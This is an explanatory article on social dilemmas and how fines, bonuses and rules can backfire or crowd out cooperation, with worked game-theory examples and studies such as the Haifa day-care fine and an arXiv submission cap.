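# Unintended incentive effects of automated interventions in social dilemmas

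## Social dilemmas and the ways an outsider can change them

A social dilemma arises when everyone does better if all cooperate, yet each party has some reason to defect (act against the common interest). For example, when fishing boats share one stock of cod, each boat earns more this season by taking a bigger catch, but the stock collapses if every boat does so. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) gives two examples involving countries. A country gains by leaving emission cuts to others, and a country that would rather live in peace arms itself anyway because it cannot be sure of its neighbour's intentions.

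Groups sometimes resolve a social dilemma on their own, through repeated dealings, reputation or custom. When they do not, an outsider may step in with a fine, a subsidy or a rule. An *intervention* is a change that an outsider makes to the payoffs, options or information of the parties in a social dilemma. The *planner* is the person, institution or program that chooses the intervention, and *the governed* are the people, firms or AI agents whose incentives it changes. The intervention's *incentive effect* is the part of its result that comes from the governed changing their behaviour in response. The planner usually relies on this effect, as when a speeding fine is meant to slow drivers down. But the governed respond to the incentives they face, which may differ from the ones the planner intended.

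### Four payoffs and two reasons to defect

The smallest social dilemma has two players, each of whom either cooperates or defects. Four numbers describe it. R is the reward each player gets when both cooperate, and P is the punishment each gets when both defect. When only one defects, the defector gets T, the temptation payoff, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, count a game as a social dilemma when it meets four conditions:

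1. R > P: mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
2. R > S: mutual cooperation beats cooperating alone.
3. R > (T + S)/2: mutual cooperation beats an even chance of being the exploiter or the exploited.
4. T > R, or P > S, or both: each player has some reason to defect.

The third condition excludes games in which two players would do best by taking turns exploiting each other. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) lists it as a group preference, while the other three are individual preferences.

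The fourth condition contains two motives. Baumann and colleagues call T − R *greed*, the gain from exploiting a cooperator, and P − S *fear*, the loss from cooperating with a defector. Kitts, Leal and colleagues (2016) stress in *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* that both words refer to payoff differences and imply nothing about feelings; a corporation can face either. With R fixed at 3 and P at 1, changing only T and S produces the three classic games. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

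| Prisoner's Dilemma (greed 1, fear 1) | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

| Chicken (greed 0.5, fear −1) | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 2, 3.5 |
| Defect | 3.5, 2 | 1, 1 |

| Stag Hunt (greed −1, fear 1) | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Defect | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Three terms from game theory describe what self-interested players will do in these tables. A *best response* is the action with the highest payoff for a player, given what the others do. A *dominant strategy* is an action that is a best response whatever the others do. In a *Nash equilibrium*, every player's action is a best response to everyone else's, so no player gains by changing only their own action.

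In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player whose partner cooperates gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the partner defects, the player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is therefore dominant, and the only equilibrium is mutual defection, which gives each player 1 when mutual cooperation would have given each 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation who had a pair of colleagues play it a hundred times in a row in 1950. Albert Tucker later added the prison story for an audience of psychologists. In that story, an outsider creates the dilemma when a prosecutor separates two suspects and offers each one freedom for testifying if the other stays silent.

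Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers head straight at each other, and swerving counts as cooperation. The best response is to do the opposite of the other player, so the game has two equilibria in which exactly one player gives way (and a third in which both choose at random). In the Stag Hunt, the best response is to do the same as the other player. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are therefore both equilibria, and which one the players reach depends on what they expect. If a player thinks the partner will cooperate with probability q, cooperating yields 3q on average and defecting yields 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q, so cooperating is better when q exceeds one half.

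The psychologist Robyn Dawes's influential 1980 definition of a social dilemma excludes Chicken and the Stag Hunt because it requires defection to be a dominant strategy, which is true only of the Prisoner's Dilemma among the three games. *The psychology of social dilemmas* (Van Lange, Joireman and colleagues, 2013) relaxes that requirement because in all three games defection is at times tempting and everyone is worse off if all defect than if all cooperate. The wider definition is more useful for a planner, since the three games call for different remedies.

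Payoff tables usually list money or points, but people care about other things too. *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments with 1,993 participants, many of whom cooperated even though defection paid more. In every experiment, cooperation rose with the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection (R relative to P). A larger temptation to defect reduced cooperation only when the same people played several games with different payoffs, and the loss from cooperating with a defector made no reliable difference. A planner who calculates a fine from the money payoffs alone therefore misjudges what many of the people governed care about.

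### Dilemmas with many players

The standard many-player version is the public goods game. Each of n players can put money into a common pot. The organiser multiplies the pot by m and divides it equally among all n players, whether or not they contributed. The game is a dilemma when 1 < m < n, because each dollar contributed then returns more than a dollar to the group but less than a dollar to the contributor. The textbook chapter *Some Classic Simultaneous-Move Games* uses four players and a multiplier of 2, so a player who contributes a dollar gets 50 cents back.

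If each of the four starts with $1, everyone ends up with $2 when all contribute and $1 when all refuse. One person who refuses while the other three contribute gets $2.50. Refusing earns a player 50 cents more than contributing, whatever the others do, so it is the dominant strategy. If the multiplier stays the same, a larger group strengthens the incentive to refuse, because with a hundred players a contributed dollar returns only two cents to the giver.

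In the public goods game, people must give something up. Van Lange and colleagues distinguish such "give some" dilemmas from "take some" dilemmas, in which people must refrain from using up a shared resource. The best-known "take some" dilemma is the pasture in Garrett Hardin's 1968 article on the tragedy of the commons, where each herdsman keeps the income from an extra cow but all of them share the damage to the grass.

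Suppose three herders share a pasture, and each cow yields 12 minus the total number of cows. The total yield peaks at 36, when there are six cows yielding 6 apiece. But if each herder keeps two cows, any one of them can raise their own income from 12 to 16 by keeping four instead. In equilibrium each herder keeps three, and the nine cows yield 3 apiece, or 27 in all. Too much restraint can be as bad as overgrazing, since three cows in total yield 9 apiece, which is also 27. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes more generally that a commons nobody uses is not ideal, and that measures against overuse may push people past the level of restraint that serves them best.

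### What a planner can change

The most obvious way for an outsider to change a social dilemma is to change its payoffs. A fine on defection lowers T and P, and a subsidy for cooperation raises R and S. Such a change can affect behaviour even if the dilemma remains. Kitts and colleagues simulated 2,500 agents on a grid, each of which played the Prisoner's Dilemma with its eight neighbours and then copied whichever neighbour had earned the most. In some ranges of greed and fear, a small cut in fear made cooperation spread, and the effect lasted after the cut ended. A small rise in greed could eliminate clusters of cooperators, and lowering greed again did not bring them back. Cooperation responded to greed and fear in much the same way when the researchers replaced the grid with a network of 2,400 large American corporations linked by shared directors. Because the agents follow a crude rule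 of imitation, the simulation is stronger evidence that the timing and direction of a payoff change can matter than that they do matter in any particular industry.

A planner can also change the payoffs without outside money by changing who bears a loss. Suppose a lone defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma above must pay the exploited partner 1.5. T falls from 4 to 2.5 and S rises from 0 to 1.5, so greed and fear both drop to −0.5 and cooperation becomes dominant. Kitts and colleagues recommend this kind of restitution because it acts on both motives at once.

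An outsider can also add or remove options. Suppose both players of the Prisoner's Dilemma can stay out, and each receives 2 whenever at least one of them does. The best response to a defector is then to stay out, so defection is no longer dominant and mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium. The players get 2 each instead of 1, though still less than the 3 they would get by cooperating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an experiment by John Orbell and Robyn Dawes in which participants who had such an option earned more on average than those who did not.

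Providing information takes the fewest resources of any intervention, but it is also the most limited. In the Stag Hunt, a believable report that the partner will probably cooperate is enough to get a player to cooperate. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same report has no effect because a selfish player defects even against a cooperator. Publishing people's past actions can still help when they will meet others later and want a good reputation, but Baumann notes that this works only if reputations are accurate and widely known.

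### A fine that works, and what it takes for granted

Now let a planner impose a fine of 2 on every defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

| With a fine of 2 | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Defect | 2, 0 | −1, −1 |

A player gets 3 for cooperating and 2 for defecting if the partner cooperates, and 0 for cooperating and −1 for defecting if the partner defects. Cooperation is therefore dominant, and both players choose it. Since greed and fear were both 1 before the fine, any fine above 1 would have had the same effect.

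The right measure of the result is *social welfare*, which is the total payoff of everyone affected minus the resources the intervention uses up. The fine raises total payoff from 2 to 6. Nobody pays the fine, because nobody defects, but somebody has to pay for inspectors or cameras. The fine improves social welfare as long as enforcement costs less than 4.

This success assumes that the planner observes defection. If inspectors catch only a fraction q of defectors, the expected fine is 2q, and defection remains dominant for players who weigh only average payoffs as long as q is below one half. It also assumes that the planner collects the fine. If half the offenders never pay a penalty of 2, the average penalty is 1, and a player has no reason to prefer either action. A third assumption is that motives stay fixed. If the fine weakens a sense of duty that already led people to cooperate,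 part of the fine only replaces the motivation it removed.

The fourth assumption, that no other way to defect exists, is the easiest to overlook. Suppose a player can give up 0.5 of their payoff to disguise a defection and escape the fine. Disguised defection yields 3.5 against a cooperator and 0.5 against a defector, open or disguised. In every case this is more than open defection or cooperation would yield, so both players choose it and end with 0.5 each, for a total of 1. Without the fine, their total would have been 2.

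The example also treats the players as identical. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) extends the same conditions to unequal players by giving each one separate values of R, S, T and P. If the second player's temptation payoff is 5.5 and nothing else changes, a fine of 2 still makes cooperation dominant for the first player. But the second player does better by defecting against a cooperator, which yields 3.5 after the fine. The first player then gets 0, less than the 1 they would have received from mutual defection without a fine.

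### From a fixed formula to a program that learns

An *automated intervention* is one whose terms a program sets or applies without a human decision in each case. In the simplest kind, people choose the rule and the program only applies it, as when a camera reads a number plate and a computer issues a fixed fine. A more elaborate program calculates the terms case by case, for instance by paying each household for using less electricity than a model predicts it would have used. The most autonomous programs set the incentives themselves and revise them as they observe behaviour. Baumann and colleagues built a small planner of this kind, which observes two learning agents playing the matrix games above and adjusts their extra rewards and penalties to try to maximise their total payoff.

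Which of the fine's assumptions are fragile depends on where the intervention falls in this range. A fixed formula applies its designers' assumptions to every case, including cases that an official would have recognised as odd. A learning planner can raise a fine that proves too small, but only in response to behaviour that its data record as defection. If the players in the disguised-defection example fool the sensors as well as the inspectors, the program records two cooperators, and nothing in its data prompts a change.

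## What counts as an intervention that backfires

An intervention *backfires* when its goal is worse served than it would have been without the intervention. The comparison is with what would otherwise have happened, which may differ from what happened before. If burglaries in a city were rising by 10 percent a year and rise by only 4 percent after the city installs street lights, the lights may well have worked. The definition also depends on the goal, so saying that an intervention backfired means little unless we know what the planner was trying to achieve.

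### The direct part and the incentive part

Let x be the strength of an intervention, such as the size of a fine, with x = 0 meaning no intervention. Let a(x) be what the governed do at strength x, and let w(a, x) be the resulting social welfare. (If the planner has a narrower goal, such as fewer road deaths, w measures that goal instead.) The total effect of the intervention is then the sum of two differences:

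w(a(x), x) − w(a(0), 0) = [w(a(0), x) − w(a(0), 0)] + [w(a(x), x) − w(a(0), x)]

The first bracket is the direct part, meaning what the intervention would do if everyone carried on as before. The second is the incentive part, meaning the further effect of people changing their behaviour in response. For a small change in x, the same split is dw/dx = ∂w/∂x + (∂w/∂a)(da/dx). The incentive part is the product of how much the goal depends on the behaviour and how far that behaviour moves, so the size of the response alone doesn't determine how harmful it is.

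The fine of 2 on defection backfired because players could escape it by paying 0.5 for a disguise. If both players had kept defecting openly, the fine would only have moved money from them to the treasury, so the direct part is zero (leaving out the cost of enforcement). But both bought the disguise, and total payoff fell from 2 to 1, so the incentive part is −1.

An incentive effect causes a backfire only if its harm exceeds any direct gain from the intervention. Suppose a government releases 100 tonnes of young cod to rebuild a stock and judges the result by the tonnage in the water at the end of the year. The release attracts boats, which catch more than they otherwise would have. If natural deaths and growth cancel out, the release backfires when the extra catch exceeds 100 tonnes.

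| Extra catch (tonnes) | Direct part | Incentive part | Total effect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | +100 | −30 | +70 | Reduced gain |
| 100 | +100 | −100 | 0 | Failure |
| 130 | +100 | −130 | −30 | Backfire |

People often call all three rows "backfiring", but only in the last would the government have been better off doing nothing, even ignoring the money it spent. With an extra catch of 30 tonnes, the release is still worthwhile if it is cheap enough.

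An intervention has a harmful side effect when it damages something outside its goal. If a hatchery meant to increase cod stocks pollutes an oyster bed, the pollution is a harmful side effect even if the stocks grow. A planner whose goal is social welfare must count both the damage to the oysters and the income from the extra cod caught, so the same programme can backfire on one goal and succeed on another.

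For example, the Australian state of Victoria made bicycle helmets compulsory in 1990. Fewer young people cycled afterwards, apparently because many of them thought helmets unfashionable. The law did well at reducing head injuries, partly because of this drop in cycling, but it may have backfired on overall health. In a model built at Macquarie University in Sydney, the harm from lost exercise outweighs the benefit of the injuries that helmets prevent.

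### A bonus that makes cooperators defect

An incentive can also harm some interactions between the players it governs while improving others. Suppose pairs of players repeatedly play the same Prisoner's Dilemma as before, with 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. To help pairs recover when cooperation breaks down, the planner pays every cooperator a bonus of 3, but only in a round that follows a defection by either player.

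Two players can collect this bonus repeatedly by alternating between mutual defection and mutual cooperation. Each gets 1 in the first round and 3 + 3 = 6 in the second, an average of 3.5 per round, compared with 3 for constant cooperation. With a bonus of size b, the average is (1 + 3 + b)/2, which exceeds 3 whenever b is above 2.

The players must also be patient, because the loss comes before the bonus. Economists measure patience with a *discount factor* δ, the present value of one point received a round later. Over two rounds, alternation is worth 1 + δ(3 + b) and constant cooperation is worth 3 + 3δ. Alternation is better when δb > 2, so with a bonus of 3 it is better for any pair with δ above 2/3.

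The bonus is a transfer from the planner to the players, so social welfare counts only the payoffs of the underlying game.

| Average per round | Constant cooperation, no bonus | Constant defection, no bonus | Alternation with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff to each player | 3 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Cost to the planner | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Social welfare | 6 | 2 | 4 |

A pair that always cooperated before the rule loses 2 points of welfare a round, and a pair that always defected gains 2. A defection triggers the bonus and a player must cooperate to collect it, so the planner would pay neither pair if behaviour stayed the same, and the direct part of the effect is zero for both. If a share s of all pairs always cooperated beforehand and the rest always defected, the average effect is −2s + 2(1 − s), or 2 − 4s. The rule therefore backfires overall if more than half of the pairs were already cooperating.

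Pairs who already cooperate cannot simply ignore the bonus, because it removes the threat that deterred them from defecting. Without the bonus, a player who defects against a cooperator gains 1 point once, then loses 2 points in every later round because both players defect. This threat sustains cooperation when δ is at least 1/3. With the bonus, a player who has just defected can secure the equivalent of 3 points a round by cooperating whenever the bonus is on offer. If the partner defects in retaliation, the cooperator still gets 0 + 3, and the bonus remains available. If the partner cooperates, the player gets 6, which more than makes up for a poor round afterwards. Defecting therefore brings 4 points now and the equivalent of at least 3 a round from then on, so constant cooperation is no longer an equilibrium, however patient the players are.

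Patient players need a way to enforce alternation. In a bonus round, a player who defects against a cooperator gives up 2 points but keeps the bonus on offer for the next round, which is tempting when δ is above 2/3. The pair can deter this by agreeing that an offender must be the lone cooperator from then on, earning 3 a round instead of 3.5. Even under this punishment, welfare is still 4 a round, since one player gets 0 and the other 4 from the game itself.

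The planner could easily miss this. The players prefer the scheme to constant cooperation, so a survey would find them content. And if the planner judges the bonus by how often pairs return to cooperation after a defection, alternating pairs score 100 percent. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop being a good measure when it becomes a target. A bounty on pests has the same weakness if people can breed the pests.

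### Why planners do not see it coming

The sociologist Robert Merton gave the standard list of reasons for unintended effects in a 1936 article, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*. Two of them are ignorance and error. A planner may not be able to tell which pairs already cooperate, or may have the facts but reason badly from them, often by repeating what worked last time. For example, a trial of the bonus on constant defectors would succeed, and the planner might then extend it to everyone.

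Merton's next two reasons concern what the planner wants. Someone absorbed in an immediate interest, such as ending a breakdown before the next board meeting, may not consider later effects at all. Someone who acts from a basic value may think the action is required whatever its consequences. Better information does not help much in either case, because the planner is not trying to forecast.

The last reason is the self-defeating prophecy, in which the people governed learn of a prediction and change the behaviour it was about. For example, if an official warns that a reservoir will run dry in August, households may believe the warning and save enough water to make it false. Merton's subject was wider than backfire, since an unanticipated consequence can be welcome, and he refused to conclude whether social planning in general can work.

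The economist Robert Lucas made a narrower argument in 1976, now known as the Lucas critique. Governments at the time compared policies by running them through large statistical models of past data. Lucas argued that the relationships in such a model summarise people's decisions, and that people choose what suits them best under the current policy. If the policy changes, their decisions change, and so do the relationships. The model therefore becomes unreliable when the government uses it to judge a new policy. It may still forecast well as long as policy stays the same, so a good forecasting record does not show that it can evaluate a change.

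The usual example is the Phillips curve, a past pattern in which unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. A government might rely on this pattern and accept more inflation in exchange for more jobs. But once workers and firms expect higher inflation, they build it into their wages and prices, and the pattern shifts.

The error can be large with the alternating bonus. Suppose that before the bonus, cooperating pairs defect by accident in one round out of a hundred. A planner who extrapolates from these records expects to pay two bonuses of 3 every hundred rounds, or 0.06 a round. Once the pairs alternate, the planner pays 3 a round, fifty times as much.

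Merton's list mostly describes planners who know too little or do not consider the consequences. Lucas adds the premise that people understand a new policy and adjust to it, so even a careful planner with excellent data goes wrong. Where people do not notice the policy or cannot act on it, the old estimates may still be accurate enough. The critique also does not determine the direction of the error. People's adjustment can make a policy work better than the old data suggested, and finding out whether the incentive part is positive or negative requires a model of the particular case.

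### A record month after a cap

arXiv is an online repository where researchers post papers, usually before peer review. Volunteer moderators check what comes in, and their time is a shared resource: each author gains from one more submission, and everyone waits longer as the queue grows. On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month. Moderators had previously set such limits at their own discretion, so the cap replaced a human judgement with a count that a program could apply.

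The cap followed rapid growth in submissions. Boboris (2026) reported in the policy announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, that submissions rose from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. arXiv also received almost 9,000 support tickets in September 2026. Gault (2026) reported for the news site 404 Media that arXiv complained of "thin papers of narrow scope" and of authors who split one study into several articles. AI tools make both easier to produce.

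Submissions then rose again. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported 42,152 in October, a new record. This increase does not show that the cap backfired, or even that it failed.

One problem is that the goal appears to have been shorter delays and a fairer use of moderators' time, more than a smaller total. Boboris described the cap as a stopgap to give arXiv time to improve its moderation tools and work out what to expect of authors who use AI. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault that a fairly small share of authors were submitting many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time, so that good papers could wait for days or weeks. Delays and the use of moderators' time can both improve while submissions rise, if the new papers are easier to check.

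The other problem is the lack of a comparison without the cap. Submissions nearly doubled in the two years to September 2026, growing about 2.8 percent a month. If that trend had continued without a cap, October would have had roughly 41,500 submissions, about 600 fewer than the actual total. But October has one more day than September, and submissions per day rose only 1.1 percent, which is slower than the trend. October has also set records in earlier years. One month's total can't show whether the cap reduced submissions, had no effect or increased them slightly.

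A cap can change incentives. An author with five thin papers now has a reason to combine them into two thicker ones, which is presumably what arXiv would like. But the limit applies only to the person who submits, not to everyone on the author list, and the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expected large collaborations to get around it by having different co-authors submit. At two papers each, about 21,000 submitters could account for October's total, and the rule doesn't limit the number of submitters.

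If co-authors took turns submitting, the same papers would arrive under different names, so the cap would fail without backfiring. It could backfire if inexperienced submitters made more mistakes and generated more support tickets, or if authors came to see two papers a month as a quota to fill. The October figures contain no evidence of either. If rejected authors moved their papers to other repositories, the moderators there would have more work as a side effect.

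### Hirschman's objection

The economist Albert Hirschman thought that people are far too quick to claim that a reform has backfired. Hirschman (1988), in *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, examined this claim as the "perverse effect", and his 1991 book *The Rhetoric of Reaction* discussed it alongside two other standard arguments against reform. The web page *Reactionary rhetoric* reproduces his definitions. Under the perversity thesis, an attempt to improve some feature of society worsens the condition it was meant to improve. Under the futility thesis, the attempt changes nothing, and under the jeopardy thesis, it does too much harm because it endangers something valuable that people achieved earlier. These correspond closely to backfire, failure and harmful side effects.

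Writing later about the book in The American Prospect, Hirschman described all three as arguments that reactionaries had used repeatedly since the French Revolution. *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2022) notes that the left uses them as well, though Hirschman considered them a special favourite of the right. Hirschman's point has force because the perversity thesis is easy to produce. Almost any intervention gives someone a new reason to do something undesirable, and a critic can describe that response before anyone has looked for it. If critics predict perversity about as often for reforms that succeed as for reforms that fail, their predictions don't help distinguish between the two.

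This objection applies to careless claims and cannot show that backfire is rare. The alternating bonus does lower welfare among cooperators, given its assumptions, but a worked example proves only that backfire is possible. Claiming that a particular intervention backfired requires evidence of the size of both its direct effect and its incentive effect, and a story about motives gives only the sign of the incentive effect.

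The most useful evidence comes from a comparison group that did not get the intervention, ideally chosen at random. To test the bonus, a planner could give it to half of the pairs by lottery and compare payoffs net of transfers. The planner should also report results separately for pairs that cooperated beforehand and pairs that did not. If the two kinds were equally common, a loss of 2 in one group and a gain of 2 in the other would average to zero, and a trial that reported only the average would miss both effects.

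Observing how people respond to the intervention also helps identify the cause. If a bonus causes alternation, defections should cluster in every second round, appear after the bonus begins and fade if the planner withdraws it, though they may fade slowly or incompletely where a penalty or reward has changed people's attitudes. A fall in welfare without any such pattern would point to another cause.

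arXiv introduced its cap for everyone at once, so there is no untouched group of submitters. The nearest substitute is to compare authors who used to send in more than two papers a month with authors who never did, and to look at moderators' hours, rejection rates and waiting times as well as totals. Even this comparison goes wrong if heavy submitters hand their papers to colleagues who rarely used the site, because the cap then raises the count in the group that was supposed to be unaffected. A researcher would have to follow the author lists on the papers, and not just the accounts that uploaded them.

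## Fines and rewards that weaken the willingness to cooperate

*Crowding out* happens when an incentive weakens the moral or social motives that already supported a behaviour, such as a sense of duty, concern for others or pride in one's work.

The survey *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, 2012) begins with a recollection by the economist Thomas Schelling, who was a junior member of the US president's staff in the early 1950s. Friday meetings at the White House often ran late and resumed on Saturday morning, and nobody objected. After the president ordered overtime pay for Saturday work, the Saturday meetings almost disappeared. Perhaps the staff stopped feeling that they were doing something important. But the order also made Saturday meetings cost money, which gave whoever controlled the budget a reason to hold fewer of them. Some experiments on crowding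 out have a similar second explanation.

### Why a small fine can do worse than a large one

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes distinguish two forms of crowding out. In the categorical form, any incentive, however small, lowers the motive to cooperate by a fixed amount. In the marginal form, each additional unit of the incentive lowers it further. Both can happen at once.

Their model, slightly simplified, works as follows. Let m be the value a person places on cooperating for its own sake when there is no fine, in the same units as the payoffs. Let c be the share of this motive that disappears as soon as any fine exists, and k the further share that disappears with each unit of the fine. With a fine of x, the person's total extra reason to cooperate is

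x + m(1 − c − kx)

Without a fine, the total motivation to cooperate is m, so the fine changes it by x(1 − mk) − mc. If mk is less than 1, fines smaller than mc/(1 − mk) lower the total and larger ones raise it. If mk is greater than 1, each unit of the fine removes more motivation than it adds, so raising the fine lowers the total further until the original motive is gone. Further increases then have their full effect.

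In a Prisoner's Dilemma where greed and fear are both 1, a player cooperates when the extra reason to do so exceeds 1. A player with motive m = 1.5 therefore cooperates without a fine. Suppose that under categorical crowding out, any fine cuts m from 1.5 to 0.6, and that under marginal crowding out, each unit of the fine cuts m by 2. The table gives the player's extra reason to cooperate in each case.

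| Fine | No crowding out | Categorical | Marginal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.3 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 0.6 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 1.2 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

With categorical crowding out, a fine of 0.3 turns a cooperator into a defector. If both players respond this way, their total payoff falls from 6 to 2. Doubling the fine to 0.6 restores cooperation. With marginal crowding out, the player keeps cooperating under a fine of 0.3 but defects under a fine of 0.6.

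In both cases a fine above 1 is enough to secure cooperation, even from players who have no other motive to cooperate. But if only one offender in ten is caught, a fine of 3 has an expected value of only 0.3, too little to secure cooperation by itself. A fine can also push the motive to cooperate below zero. If people resent the fine enough to defect out of spite, even one above 1 can fail.

An incentive can crowd out some of people's willingness to cooperate and still work. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes warn that when researchers see an incentive working, they often wrongly conclude that no crowding out has occurred. Their main example is a public goods experiment by Irlenbusch and Ruchala with 192 German students, in which the highest contributor in a group could win a bonus.

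| Bonus | Contribution of a purely selfish player | Average actual contribution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 37.0 |
| 12 | 30 | 38.3 |
| 60 | 50 | 53.1 |

The large bonus raised contributions, but the amount that people gave beyond the selfish level shrank from 12 to 3. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes drew a line through the two bonus results and extended it to a bonus near zero, where the predicted contribution is 34.6. This is 2.5 less than people gave with no bonus, and that difference would be the categorical part of the crowding out. The predicted contribution also rises by 0.31 for each unit of bonus, whereas selfish players would have raised theirs by 0.42. On these estimates, any bonus below about 8 would have reduced contributions. But nobody tested a bonus that small, and two points can't show whether the relationship is linear, so the figure of 8 is little more than a guess.

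Heyman and Ariely asked people how willing they would be to help a stranger load a sofa into a van. People were less willing to help for a small payment than for no payment, and most willing for a moderate one.

### A price for coming late

One possible reason a small incentive can weaken the motive to cooperate is that people treat it as a price. If they pay, they no longer feel they are doing anything wrong.

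The best-known evidence comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a 20-week study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, in 1998. The centres closed at four o'clock, and a teacher had to wait with any child whose parents were late. After four weeks, six centres chosen at random announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) for each child collected more than ten minutes late. They added it to the monthly bill, which was normally 1,400 shekels. Twelve weeks later they withdrew the fine without explanation. The averages below come from the study's weekly counts.

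| Late collections per centre per week | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–8, fine in force | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| Weeks 9–16, fine in force | 18.5 | 9.3 |
| Weeks 17–20, fine withdrawn | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Fining parents for collecting their children late backfired. At the centres, which had about 34 children each, late collections rose from roughly one in twenty to one in nine. Lateness increased in all six centres and stayed high for the four weeks after the fine ended.

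Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations, and only the first is crowding out. Before the fine, parents saw the teacher's extra time as a kindness that they should not abuse. The fine turned it into a service for sale, and a cheap one, since a babysitter charged 15 to 20 shekels an hour. This explains why lateness increased, but not why it stayed high after the fine was removed. To explain that, they have to assume further that people go on treating something as a commodity once it has had a price.

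The other explanation assumes that parents are entirely selfish. Their contract did not specify what would happen if they came late, and a parent who was late too often might have feared that the centre would expel the child. A fine of 10 shekels suggested that the centre would do nothing worse. In the formal version, an owner is either severe and able to expel a child, or mild and able only to charge a fine. Parents limit their lateness because they do not know which kind of owner they face. Once an owner charges the fine, they conclude that she is mild, and they come as late as they like if the extra time is worth more to them than the fine. They still believe she is mild after she withdraws the fine.

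The second explanation fits the whole pattern without any change in moral motives, but Gneezy and Rustichini say they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right. The answer matters to a day-care manager. If parents learned that the centre was lenient, the manager could announce a small fine together with a serious penalty for repeated lateness. If they came to see lateness as something they could buy, the serious penalty might still deter them, but it would not restore their sense of obligation.

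In a separate experiment, the same researchers gave people 50 questions from an intelligence test. People paid a tenth of a shekel per correct answer did worse than those who were not offered payment per answer. This supports the idea that a tiny payment can change how people see a task, though answering test questions is not a social dilemma.

In *Is a fine still a price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2020) looked for the day-care effect in surveys on MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They described the situation to respondents and introduced one of two fines or a measure based on social norms. The fines reduced lateness, and respondents returned to their original behaviour when the fines ended. A parallel survey about reporting income for tax gave the same result. Respondents cared about social norms, and the surveys showed very little sign that the fines weakened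 this concern.

The survey result is evidence against the simpler idea that a fine immediately makes most people see an obligation as something they can pay to avoid. It does not refute the Haifa result, because what people say they would do can differ from what they do at the end of a working day. Lateness in Haifa also took several weeks to climb, as if parents were testing how much they could get away with, and people can't do that in a survey.

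Gneezy and Rustichini expected a large enough fine to reduce lateness. They noted that many American day-care centres charge larger fines, in proportion to the length of the delay, and seem to have few late parents.

### A weak rule about firewood

A fine can also crowd out cooperation when it comes with a rule from outside the group. Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis (1999) tested this with 112 villagers in rural Colombia in *Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out*. Players in groups of eight repeatedly chose how many months, from zero to eight, to spend collecting firewood in a shared forest. Collecting earned the player points but eroded the soil and made everyone's water dirtier. The group earned the most if everyone chose one month. In the selfish equilibrium, everyone chose six and earned about 24 percent as much. The villagers chose about 4.3 months on average.

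After eight to eleven rounds, five of the groups learned of a new rule that allowed only one month. In each round, a player had a one-in-sixteen chance of being inspected, and the penalty was 100 points for each month above the limit. The expected penalty was 6.25 points for each extra month. This was too little to make a selfish player obey the rule, but it lowered the selfish equilibrium from six months to five, which would have raised expected earnings by 73 percent.

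The villagers largely complied at first, but then gradually complied less. By the last three rounds they were collecting for 4.1 months. The table compares their choices with the selfish best response.

| Groups under the rule | Last three rounds before it | First three rounds under it | Last three rounds under it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average earnings per round | 403 | 537 | 366 |
| Months below the selfish best response | 3.5 | 5.0 | 1.7 |

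Cardenas and colleagues conclude that the rule replaced concern for the group with self-interest. The nine other groups had no rule but could talk for three minutes between rounds. Their average earnings rose from 370 to 471 points, and the gain lasted.

The evidence that the rule backfired is weaker than it appears from the final rounds alone. Over all nine rounds under the rule, the regulated groups earned 449 points a round, compared with 377 before it. They were worse off only at the end, and some of that loss was the penalties themselves, which only transfer points from the players to the regulator. For players who collect for 4.1 months, penalties average about 20 points a round, or roughly half of the fall from 403 to 366 points.

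The average also combines very different results. One of the five groups became much more cooperative under the rule and ended on 641 points a round, while the other four fell from an average of 373 to 296. There was also no comparison group that continued without a rule or a chance to talk, so we do not know how much cooperation would have declined anyway.

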